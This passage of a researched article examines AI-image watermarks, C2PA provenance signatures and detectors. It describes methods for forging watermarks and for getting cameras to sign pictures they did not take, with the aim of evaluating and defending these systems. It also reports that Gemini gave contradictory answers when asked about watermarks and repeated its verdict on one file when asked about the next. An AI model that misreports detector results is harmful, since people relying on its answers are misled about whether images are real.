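The image generator can be public, but the forger must not have the watermark key or the hashing network, or be able to submit pictures to the detector. Keeping the network secret includes hiding which encoders it uses. Encoders are existing programs that turn pictures into lists of numbers, and many are public.

The team tested how much a leak would help a forger who could make tiny changes to a regenerated picture. When the forger guessed one of the network's three encoders correctly, the detector accepted at most 9.2% of forgeries. It accepted 60.2% when the forger knew all three encoders and 82.6% when the forger had the network itself. An extra check that lightly redraws each picture before comparing it stopped all of these attacks, but a forger who knew about the check might get around it.

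Cryptography protects the key, but no mathematical result similarly protects the hashing network, and the paper lists the three encoders so that others can repeat the experiments. A company that adopted Tripwire-WM would therefore need to choose its own encoders. It would also have to restrict access to the detector, which would make the system less useful to journalists and the public. Text watermarks have the same problem, because a forger can use an open detector to test drafts.

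Even if none of its secrets leak, Tripwire-WM compares content only coarsely. Its hashing network can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same scene with a different individual would pass the check. A forger could probably take a genuine picture of a man receiving an envelope and give him a politician's face, and many damaging forgeries would be of this kind.

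### Images built from tokens

Some generators work like language models and build a picture from tokens, each chosen from a fixed *codebook* of visual elements. LlamaGen, for example, makes a small picture from 256 tokens and has a codebook of 16,384. Developers can watermark such a model with green lists, as in text. To check a picture, the detector converts it back into tokens and counts how many are green.

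In *CHORD*, Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that rotating a picture by five degrees changed 96% of its tokens. If the green list depends on the exact preceding tokens, such an edit also changes the list. A watermark that uses the same list for every picture survives editing much better, but the team could work out that list with 99% accuracy from 500 marked pictures.

The Chord watermark bases each list mainly on an average of the preceding block of 32 tokens. Editing an image usually replaces a token with a similar one, so the average barely changes, and a trained network assigns similar lists to similar averages. Unrelated images have quite different averages, which makes the lists hard to learn by counting.

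The team compared Chord with ClusterMark, which sorts the codebook into 64 groups of similar tokens and chooses the green groups based on the preceding token's group. A forger collected 500 pictures from each system, estimated the green lists and rewrote 300 unmarked pictures to match. ClusterMark's detector accepted 96.3% of the forgeries, and Chord's accepted 2.0%. At the thresholds used, both detectors also accept about 1% of unmarked pictures, so the attack had almost no effect on Chord.

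ClusterMark is easy to learn because it has few rules. The forger has to learn the colour of each of 64 groups for each of 64 possible preceding groups, which makes 4,096 yes-or-no answers. The 500 pictures contain 128,000 tokens, or about 31 for each answer. Chord's lists change continuously with the average, so no small table can describe them.

Chord's result covers only forgers who estimate the lists in this way. A forgery method that works on one watermark can also fail on another. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) tried to forge ClusterMark by adjusting a photograph towards a single marked picture, and succeeded only when they had the detector's exact encoder. Taken alone, that paper suggests ClusterMark is fairly safe from forgery.

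### Whether image models inherit hidden marks

A language model can pick up a watermark from watermarked text in its training data, an effect called radioactivity. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also happens in image models. They generated watermarked images with one model, trained a second model on them and checked the second model's output for the watermark.

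The existing watermarks that researchers tested did not survive in latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. These models compress each picture before learning from it, and the compression erased some watermarks. Others disappeared as the model learned to remove noise added to the compressed pictures during training. Watermarks could pass into diffusion models that work directly on pixels, but developers usually train those on tiny pictures, such as 32 by 32 pixels.

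Later work found marks that latent diffusion models do inherit. *HMARK* (2025) describes a watermark designed to be inherited, which alters the meaningful features of a picture that a model has to learn in order to draw well. In *SERUM* (2026), Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues add one fixed pattern of noise to the starting noise of every picture. Their detector could still find the mark in the outputs of other models they trained on these pictures.

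A model can learn only what its training pictures have in common, which would explain the contrast with undetectable watermarks. SERUM repeats one pattern, while PRC chooses fresh signs that look random to anyone without the key, including a program that trains a model. The model could still copy a PRC mark by memorising a whole picture, but it has no general pattern to learn. Watermarks that new models inherit easily may therefore also be easy for forgers to learn.

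### BitMark and the filtering of training data

BitMark, for example, marks the output of Infinity, a generator that describes a picture with a long series of bits, by making the bits alternate between 0 and 1 more often than they otherwise would. The same rule applies to every picture. *BitMark* (2025) reports that other models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, inherit the mark, and that the detector recognised 99.7% of outputs from a model with the same architecture as the original.

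Image models can deteriorate when developers train them on too many generated pictures, so a developer might want to exclude both Infinity's output and pictures from models trained on it. Inheritance of the watermark was meant to help identify the pictures from those later models. However, Müller and colleagues showed in April 2026 that BitMark's detector can't both recognise inherited marks and reject forged ones.

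Researchers averaged 5,000 watermarked pictures, found a regular texture and imitated it by adding a faint pattern to ordinary photographs. They needed the detector to tune the pattern on 100 pictures, but could then reuse the pattern without limit. The table shows how strongly the detector responded to different pictures, with the paper's median p-values converted to z scores. A higher score means stronger evidence of the watermark.

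| Picture | Mark | z score |
|---|---|---|
| From Infinity retrained on data that was 10% marked | Inherited | 3.5 |
| From Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained on 50% marked data | Inherited | 4.0 |
| Photograph with the faintest added pattern | Forged | 4.5 |
| Photograph with a medium pattern | Forged | 5.7 |
| From Infinity retrained on 25% marked data | Inherited | 6.7 |
| From Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained on 100% marked data | Inherited | 7.4 |
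| Photograph with the strongest pattern | Forged | 9.9 |
| From Infinity retrained on 50% marked data | Inherited | 15.6 |
| New picture generated from a marked picture's noise | Forged | 17.7 |

No threshold separates inherited marks from forged ones. A threshold low enough to detect the marks in the first two rows would also accept typical forgeries of every kind in the table. A threshold of 20 would reject most forgeries and still detect Infinity's own pictures, which score far higher than anything in the table, but it would miss nearly all the inherited marks. Low shares of marked data are also the more realistic case, since few developers would train a model mostly on another company's output.

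Photographers and artists can use forged watermarks to keep their work out of training data. If a developer discards every picture that carries BitMark, a photographer can add the mark to real photographs so that the filter discards them too. Müller and colleagues call this "Watermark Mimicry" and present it partly as a form of protection. It works only against developers who use the filter, and they could stop using it if they suspected that real photographs were being marked.

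When a developer filters watermarked images out of training data, forged marks cause the filter to remove real pictures along with generated ones, and the forger chooses which ones. A rival or a vandal could mark other people's photographs and post the copies. The developer could limit the damage by keeping any picture reliably dated to before the generator existed, whatever the detector reports. That wouldn't protect new photographs, which the model needs to learn about recent events.

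Mimicry could also harm the photographer. The mark that keeps a photograph out of one company's training data also causes everyone else's detectors to label it as AI-generated. A news photographer who used the mark might later have to prove that the picture was real.

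## What a signed provenance record proves

Forgers can copy hidden watermarks because the marks tolerate editing, which digital signatures do not. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, uses signatures in its manifests, also called Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and some image generators now attach them too.

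### From the camera to the validator

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026), the camera first writes a set of *assertions*, or statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and a small preview. One assertion holds a *hash* of the picture, a short number that the camera computes from the file. A common method gives a 256-bit hash, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.

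The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the *claim*, and signs the claim with its private key. It stores all of this in the image file, together with a certificate in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is. If the photographer crops the picture in a C2PA editing program, the program adds a manifest with its own signature and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.

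To check a record, a program called a validator recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, and traces the certificate to an authority on its *trust list*. The table shows what happens when a forger tries to alter the picture and repair the record.

| What the forger does | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a pixel | The picture doesn't match the recorded hash |
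| Also replaces the recorded hash | The assertion doesn't match the claim |
| Also corrects the claim | The signature fails |
| Also signs the new claim with a home-made key | The signature passes, but the certificate leads to nobody on the trust list |
| Gets a trusted camera to sign the altered picture | Nothing wrong |

C2PA has different words for the last two outcomes. A manifest is *valid* if nobody has changed it since signing, its certificate was in date and no check has found the certificate revoked. It is *trusted* if the certificate also leads to the trust list. By these definitions, a manifest with a home-made certificate could be valid without being trusted, so a website that displays only "valid" doesn't tell readers what they most need to know, which is whether the certificate leads to the trust list.

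### Why a model cannot imitate a signature

An image model can draw the Content Credentials icon as easily as it can draw a ministry's seal, but a string of characters that only looks like a signature will fail the validator's check. One signature method that C2PA allows produces 512-bit strings, and only about one in 10⁷⁷ strings of that length passes for a given claim and key.

More training wouldn't help a model forge a valid signature. A model learns to draw a seal because a slightly better likeness gets a slightly better score, but a signature with one wrong bit fails just as a random string does. Two photographs that differ by one pixel also have unrelated signatures, so signed examples contain no pattern that a model could feasibly learn.

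An AI company can still attach a real signature to its model's pictures. The company's software holds the key and signs each picture after the model has made it, and the manifest should record that AI was involved.

### What validity covers

A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed the claim and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The holder is usually a device or a program, because version 2.0 of the specification (2024) stopped covering the identity of people and organisations. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that the check cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true.

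In a paper answering common criticisms, C2PA (2025) writes that Content Credentials make no judgement about whether provenance information is "true". Its security guidance gives the example of a photograph of a television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but a viewer may think it photographed the event on the screen directly. A valid manifest can also contradict a watermark in the same picture, a problem that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines.

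A missing manifest proves very little. Screenshots, compression and most uploads remove it, and few pictures ever have one. C2PA said when announcing version 2.3 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Yet IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, an ongoing survey by the body that sets metadata standards for news photographs, had found manifests in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Suppose that half of all pictures are fake, that no fakes have a manifest and that 0.22% of genuine pictures do. Finding no manifest would then raise the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to 50.06%.

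C2PA offers a way to recover a lost manifest. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest online and hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark, which a validator uses to look up the manifest. But if the picture has been compressed, it no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so the validator cannot determine whether someone has altered the picture or the lookup has returned the wrong manifest. The link between picture and manifest is then only as reliable as the watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites research in which this lookup attached the history of somebody else's work to specially made pictures.

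### A certificate in Leica's name

Soon after Leica's M11-P camera came out, a technology writer made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG" and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy. Adobe's public verification website reported that Leica had signed the picture and displayed Leica's red logo beside it. The signature was mathematically valid, but it was made with the writer's own key. The website seems to have relied on the name in the certificate without checking who had issued it. Comparing the key with Leica's would have exposed the trick.

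A trust list prevents this kind of impersonation if validators use it. C2PA introduced an official list in its January 2024 specification, but says it managed the list internally and unofficially until it opened its conformance programme to the public in 2025. It planned to freeze the older, interim list on 1 January 2026.

The list shifts part of the risk to the certificate authorities. If one of them issues a certificate to a fraudster, every validator that trusts that authority will accept the fraudster's signatures. C2PA's security guidance identifies this as a threat, along with stolen keys and the misuse of legitimate devices.

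### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a fault in the camera's software let it sign pictures it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* stresses that Horshack bypassed the camera's cryptography and did not have to break it. He never needed the private key. Secure hardware, which Microsoft has proposed for protecting keys, would make a key harder to steal, but a camera with a perfectly protected key can still sign the wrong picture.

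Nikon suspended its Authenticity Service while it worked on the fault, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). It then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest users lost that proof too, because nothing in the signatures distinguished their photographs from pictures made by exploiting the fault.

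Neither step was enough to stop the false signatures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera with a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. Validators also had to check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate, which the available tools didn't do by default. Horshack's pictures failed validation when he forced the tools to check.

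The problem lasted well into 2026. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested one of Horshack's images more than six months after the revocation, which they date to November 2025. (PetaPixel had described it as already done in September 2025.) Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool displayed the revocation, so even Verifieddit's users would not have learned why the signature was invalid.

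### The 2026 security analysis

The Nikon test was part of the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, by Golaszewski and colleagues. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member from the US National Security Agency, studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the conformance programme. They also modelled the protocol mathematically and searched the model for cases where a camera and a validator could end up with different information about the same signature.

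One research team concludes that C2PA meets none of five security goals. The coalition behind C2PA claims two of them: that validators can detect changes to a manifest, and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. The team considers three others essential: that the camera and validator agree on the time of signing, that validators agree with each other, and that the whole file is protected.

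This verdict is harsher than the one Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) gave in a talk two months earlier, where they said that C2PA did achieve its limited goal of making changes to assertions detectable. The difference probably comes from how heavily revocation counts in each assessment. The hashes and signatures detect changes as long as keys are safe. But if validators accept revoked keys, someone with a stolen, revoked key can rewrite a manifest and sign it again, and then C2PA meets none of the five goals.

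C2PA makes the online check for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because a query about a certificate can reveal which picture someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have validators download each authority's full list of revoked certificates, so that nobody learns which one they wanted to check. C2PA rules out such lists because they can be long and slow to download, and instead recommends that the signer obtain a fresh status report and store it in the file. That works if the authority revoked the certificate before the signing. It would not have helped with the pug, since a report from the day of signing could well have shown a certificate in good standing, and the specification lets a validator accept such a report without checking again.

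A camera or program can obtain a timestamp by asking an independent authority to sign the current time together with the manifest's signature. Nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The validators in the study displayed the new date without a warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement should only make a photograph look newer, but that could help someone pass off a photograph of last year's flood as today's. The team proposes that the camera include evidence of the time in the data it signs.

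*Unprotected parts.* The specification lets a signer leave parts of the file out of the hash so that a publisher can later remove private details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out its GPS data. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. A false location on the flood picture could mislead people as badly as altered pixels. The researchers suggest using additional signatures instead, which might let a publisher delete the location but not change it.

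Two conforming validators can disagree about whether a signature is valid, and even about whether AI made the picture. The team blames missing version numbers, permissive rules and certification that does not examine source code. Some disagreement is intentional, since C2PA lets each validator accept authorities that are not on the official list.

A signing certificate is valid for a limited period. Suppose a camera's certificate expired in June 2026, and the camera had signed a photograph a year earlier. With a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid when the photograph was signed, and the photograph passes. Without one, the validator checks the certificate against the current date, and the photograph fails even though nobody has altered it. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law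 requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA describes a camera that signs a photograph and says the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". This holds only if the photograph has a usable timestamp. A camera with no internet connection can't get one when it signs, but C2PA allows someone to add one later, before the certificate expires.

### Faults in the design and in its use

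In its 2025 paper, C2PA answered earlier critics by separating the specification from the products that apply it. It argued that a bad product may produce or accept bad manifests, and that the conformance programme exists to hold products to the rules. The distinction is fair, but it explains only some of the faults.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False Leica certificate | Implementation | The website accepted a name without checking the issuer |
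| Nikon's signed pug | Implementation | The camera signed a picture it had not taken |
| Validators accept revoked certificates | Mostly design | The online check is optional, though any tool could run it |
| Someone can replace a timestamp | Design | Nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp |
| Someone can change the location | Both | The specification allows unprotected parts, and Google put the location in one |
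| Validators disagree | Both | Some checks are optional, and tools apply the rules differently |
| Old manifests stop working | Both | Timestamps are optional, and a signer can omit them |
| A camera signs a photograph of a screen | Neither | A signature cannot show what was in front of the lens |

The conformance programme addresses some of the implementation faults. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the programmes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The conformance programme began with two security levels for products that create manifests. According to C2PA, a certificate authority reviews a product's architecture and the state of its software before issuing a certificate, then records the product's security level in the certificate.

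Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme relies largely on companies' reports about themselves and does not examine how a product works. They also found that it sets no security requirements for validators. Validators kept accepting Nikon's revoked certificate, which a stricter review of cameras would not have prevented.

A high level doesn't guarantee a complete record either. C2PA listed Google's Pixel 10 at the maximum level, and Golaszewski and Krawetz agreed that the phone complied with the specification, but the first version of its software left important information about the photograph out of the signed claim. The level mainly indicates how well the phone protects its key and creates its manifests.

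C2PA has fixed some of this. Version 2.3 lets a manifest state which version of the specification it follows, which should reduce disagreements between validators, but doing so is optional. In its announcement, C2PA also promised better validation and tamper detection. But the online revocation check is still optional in version 2.3, and a validator that skips it only has to return a code noting the omission. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

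They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This seems right for the general public, since most people will use whatever validator a website offers and won't know which checks it skipped. A newsroom that knows its photographers is better placed to rely on it. The specification lets a validator keep a private list of signers its user trusts, so a picture editor could accept only staff cameras. The editor could also insist on a revocation check and phone the photographer if anything looked odd.

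## When authenticity checks give the wrong answer

Most people who doubt a picture have only a detector to check it with, whereas a picture editor can phone the photographer. A detector's result can be false, or true but misunderstood. Both have happened with Google's SynthID.

### SynthID for images

SynthID adds a watermark to a picture after a model has generated it. One neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, notes that a single encoder can therefore serve all of Google's image models, and that Google can improve the decoder without changing the models. The decoder gives a score for whether the watermark is present, then tries to read a hidden message that identifies the product or customer. Google leaves some pictures unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, where the changes would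 be visible.

By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, and OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao had adopted the system. Apple followed in the autumn. Chawake (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that the update marks pictures from Apple's Image Playground app and some photographs edited with AI.

Google opened a standalone SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). It accepts images, video and audio, and covers content from Google, OpenAI, Kakao and Nvidia (Maldita.es, *SynthID*, 2026). Support for Apple's models was due "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026). The detector cannot recognise pictures from companies that don't use SynthID, such as those made with Grok or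 Meta AI, so finding no mark doesn't show that a picture is real.

Google DeepMind tested the version of its image watermark that it offers to partners against 30 kinds of alteration, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Rijo reports that the system detected 99.72% of marked pictures overall, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Under the strongest combinations of alterations, it detected 98.06%, compared with 55.96% for the best rival.

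These are the company's own laboratory results. The public detector's error rate would have to be measured on the files people actually upload, and Google does not appear to have published that figure. People had used the SynthID check in Google's Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. If half of those files were unmarked, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 25,000 false alarms.

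### Five politicians' pictures

Two weeks after the public launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

A flag on an apparently real photograph can have several causes.

| Cause | Is the watermark in the file? | Did AI change the picture? | What is wrong |
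|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No | No | The detector's reading |
| Light AI edit | Yes | Yes, perhaps trivially | The conclusion that the picture is fake |
| Forged mark | Yes | No | The conclusion that a company's AI made or edited it |

Ordinary false alarms seem unlikely to explain all five. At the laboratory rate, a team would have to upload about 5,000 unmarked pictures, on average, to get five false alarms, far more than a small team is likely to upload by hand. The real rate could be higher, though, particularly for kinds of picture that the laboratory tests didn't include. Forgery also seems unlikely, because somebody would have had to add the mark before the politicians posted the pictures.

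A light edit is a more plausible explanation for at least some of them. A member of staff might have used an AI tool to brighten a face or remove a passer-by without telling the politician. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user's knowledge. In either case, the denial would be honest even though the detector was right that the image was "made or edited".

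The original camera files could help separate these explanations. If an original has no mark but the posted copy does, something added the mark in between. If a camera with no AI features produced a file that the detector flags, the flag is a false alarm. Each cause also needs a different remedy. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but it doesn't help with light edits, where the detector has found a real mark and people misinterpret it.

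Google has told fact-checkers that a SynthID mark cannot show whether AI generated a whole picture or only modified one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. Suppose politicians post 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated and 1,000 are real photographs with a small AI edit. All 1,100 carry a mark, and the rest do not. A detector that finds every mark and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,109 pictures. About nine of those flags would be false alarms, but a reader who took every flag to mean "fake" would be wrong about 90% of the time. A larger share of lightly edited photographs will probably carry a mark as phones start to add SynthID.

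Sometimes it doesn't matter whether AI generated a whole picture or only edited it. In *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), Full Fact used SynthID to trace a picture of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools. The headscarf was the point of the picture, so using AI to add it to a real photograph would have been just as misleading. SynthID also helped fact-checkers at Snopes, who found its mark in a fake hospital picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*.

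### When the chatbot mixes up the results

Before October, most people who wanted to check a picture for Google's mark had to ask Gemini, because the standalone portal admitted only journalists and media professionals from a waiting list. Relying on Gemini added another source of error. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a photograph that the White House had doctored to make an arrested activist appear to be crying. Gemini's first answer attributed the picture to Google's AI, its second called the picture authentic, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it.

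Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a clearer pattern that July. He made a picture and a video with Gemini, took a real photograph and a real video with a phone, and uploaded them in pairs, each in a separate chat. In every chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second. It therefore reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after an AI picture, and no watermark in an AI picture uploaded after a real photograph. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and his tests seemed to confirm this. The decoder may have been right every time, and Gemini may have introduced the error when it reported the decoder's result. Laboratory tests of the decoder would not reveal a fault like this.

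### The claim that SynthID had been cracked

In April 2026 a claim spread that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID and could insert its watermark into other images. Google denied it. If the claim were true, detecting the watermark in a photograph would be much weaker evidence that the image was AI-generated, since anyone with the method could have added it.

There is little independent evidence for the claim. Researchers have forged several other image watermarks, but the experiments described earlier did not include SynthID for images, so they make the claim plausible without confirming it. Young and colleagues say that moving a watermark from one file to another is difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning. A few examples chosen by the person making the claim would not settle the matter, and neither does a denial from the company that sells the system.

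An independent laboratory could run a simple, fair test by supplying several hundred new camera photographs, having the claimant return altered copies, and running both sets through Google's detector. If the detector flagged most of the copies and almost none of the originals, the claim would be true. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though the public detector has made one easier to run. The public detector also lets forgers test their attempts, so Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to everyone.

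### Detectors that look for AI patterns

Other detectors estimate whether a picture looks like AI output instead of reading a watermark. They can examine pictures from any generator, but they often mistake real photographs for AI output. IDMO's *Audit* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five such tools and found that three frequently made this mistake. The head of ZeroGPT, which makes one of the tools, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause it. He added that news pictures from conflict zones, which people particularly want to check, often have several of these qualities.

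Microsoft's researchers suggest that the company's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them. If 5% of the pictures in a news feed are AI-made, and a detector is right about 95% of both real and fake ones, half of the pictures it flags will be real. Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. They worry most about missed fakes, but a false alarm from a trusted detector could also discredit a real photograph.

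### Reversal attacks

People can also exploit these misunderstandings. Young and colleagues use the term *reversal attack* for a manipulation that makes real media seem synthetic or synthetic media seem real.

In their first example, someone uses an AI tool to change a minor detail in a real photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces this record to "AI-generated", it discredits a real photograph. The proposed remedy is to show a small copy of the original and highlight the edited area, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters. This works only if the record is still attached or a validator can recover it, because a watermark that just signals AI involvement doesn't show what changed.

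In the opposite attack, the attacker removes the marks from an AI picture and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. A validator can reject the picture only if someone has noticed the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. The slow response to the Nikon fault suggests noticing the theft and updating the list could take months.

### Which signals Microsoft trusts

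The report examines what a verifier can conclude when a company combines three methods: a C2PA manifest, a hidden watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance, and it usually stays the same after minor changes. The team listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce, and judged 20 of them to give high confidence. The first two rows of this table cover all 20, and the table also gives three of the weaker cases.

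| Attached manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and its hash matches the file | Not needed | Not needed | The file is unchanged since signing | High |
| Missing | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | Not needed | The file is an exact copy | High |
| Missing | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | Leads to a manifest whose hash matches | Possible match | Low |
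| Missing | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | Leads to a manifest whose hash doesn't match | Someone modified the file | Low |
| Missing | Detected, but the stored manifest is missing | No match | Origin unknown | None |

The two high-confidence cases show why the report ties signed manifests to watermarks. If someone removes the manifest, the watermark can lead back to it, and the manifest's hash can then show that the file is an exact copy, which a watermark alone cannot do. A fingerprint is a weaker link because different pictures can share one, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

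The figure of 20 out of 60 counts kinds of result, some of which are much more common than others, so it doesn't mean that a third of pictures would pass. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no usable signal until C2PA spreads. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave the weaker ones to forensic specialists. That would prevent many misunderstandings, but it would leave people without an answer about most pictures that a messaging app has compressed.

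Google's public detector, by contrast, reports a watermark even without other evidence. This is reasonable for checking whether a company's AI was involved, which a watermark can show fairly well. Microsoft's standard suits the stricter test of whether a file is exactly what its signer produced.

### Why Microsoft asks for secure hardware

High confidence also depends on where the signing takes place. In a company's data centre, trusted administrators control the program that writes the manifest, but on an ordinary computer the owner can replace or modify it. The hardware may stop the owner from extracting the private key, but current computers do little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key to sign a false statement, and that signature would be valid.

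Young and colleagues therefore want cameras and other devices to use a *secure enclave*, a protected part of the hardware that the owner's other programs cannot alter. The enclave has to assemble the manifest as well as store the key, and the device has to protect the path by which the picture reaches the enclave. Protecting the key alone would not have stopped the Nikon camera from signing a picture it had not taken, because nobody stole its key. Phones are closer to providing this broader protection than computers are, because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the system and certify that the expected program is running.

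Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in a plan built around C2PA. The analysis is also largely theoretical and leaves to later studies how people understand the recommended displays. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that the company made no binding commitment to follow its own advice. Hany Farid, Getty's expert in the Stability case, had no part in the study. He thought adopting its plan across the industry would make deceiving the public "significantly harder", though skilled attackers could still get round it.

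### A valid record and a contradictory watermark

A picture can pass both a C2PA check and a watermark check even though the two results contradict each other. Alexander Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026. They generated pictures with AI, added a hidden watermark that identified them as synthetic, and signed them with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo program. The signatures were valid, but the manifests left out the field that declares AI origin, which the C2PA specification does not require.

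The team sorts pictures into four states according to whether they have a valid manifest and an AI watermark. They divide the fourth state in two, depending on what is declared in the manifest.

| State | Valid manifest? | AI watermark? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent zone | No | No |
| Fragile provenance | No | Yes |
| Authenticated content | Yes | No |
| Dual signal: verified synthetic | Yes, and it declares AI origin | Yes |
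| Dual signal: authenticated fake | Yes, but it omits AI origin | Yes |

A validator that reads only the manifest passes an authenticated fake, while a watermark detector detects the AI watermark but not the conflicting manifest. The team knew of no system in use that compared the two signals. Its joint check flags a picture if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest doesn't.

To test the check, the team prepared 500 AI pictures in four ways to produce the different states, then added 1,500 copies that it had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 correctly. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 192 of 256 hidden bits. Random bits would match about 128, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold was eight standard deviations above chance. A perfect score is not surprising with such a wide margin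 and nobody attacking the watermark.

The test covered only one image generator and one watermark. It included no real photographs, so it could not measure how often the check would wrongly flag them. The team also signed the manifests with its own certificates, which a validator that enforces C2PA's trust list would reject. A trusted program could omit the same field, so the main point still holds, but the test didn't show that any particular trusted program would.

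"Correct" also meant that the check had identified the combination of signals, not whether the picture was real. If someone removed the watermark from an AI picture and signed the picture with a manifest that omitted its AI origin, the check would class it as "authenticated content", the same as a signed camera photograph.

Contradictory signals can also arise innocently. Suppose a photographer removes a passer-by with a phone's AI eraser, which adds a watermark, then crops the picture in a program whose manifest records only the crop. Both signals are accurate, but the joint check would classify the picture as an authenticated fake. It would also misclassify a genuine photograph signed by the camera if someone had forged a watermark onto it. The check is good for finding pictures that need investigation, but it cannot determine which signal is misleading.

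### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for what people gain when they dismiss real evidence against them as fake. The dividend exists because denying evidence takes almost no effort. A guilty person can deny a real recording in the same words an innocent person would use to deny a fake one. The public therefore learns little from the denial itself and has to rely on how common it thinks convincing fakes are. As fakes become more common, a false denial becomes easier to believe.

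A misleading detector result makes it easier to dismiss a real video as fake. Suppose a viewer is 90% sure that a video of a politician taking a bribe is real, and then a detector finds an AI watermark in it. If the viewer assumes that 99.7% of fakes and 0.1% of real videos carry such a mark, the odds that the video is real fall from 9 to 1 in favour to about 110 to 1 against. But if small AI edits have left a mark on 20% of real videos, the video still has a 64% chance of being real, and the politician benefits from the viewer's mistake about what the mark means.

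Young and colleagues describe a version of this that does not alter the original picture. Someone has an AI system closely imitate a real picture, lets a detector correctly identify the imitation as synthetic, and uses that result to cast doubt on the original.

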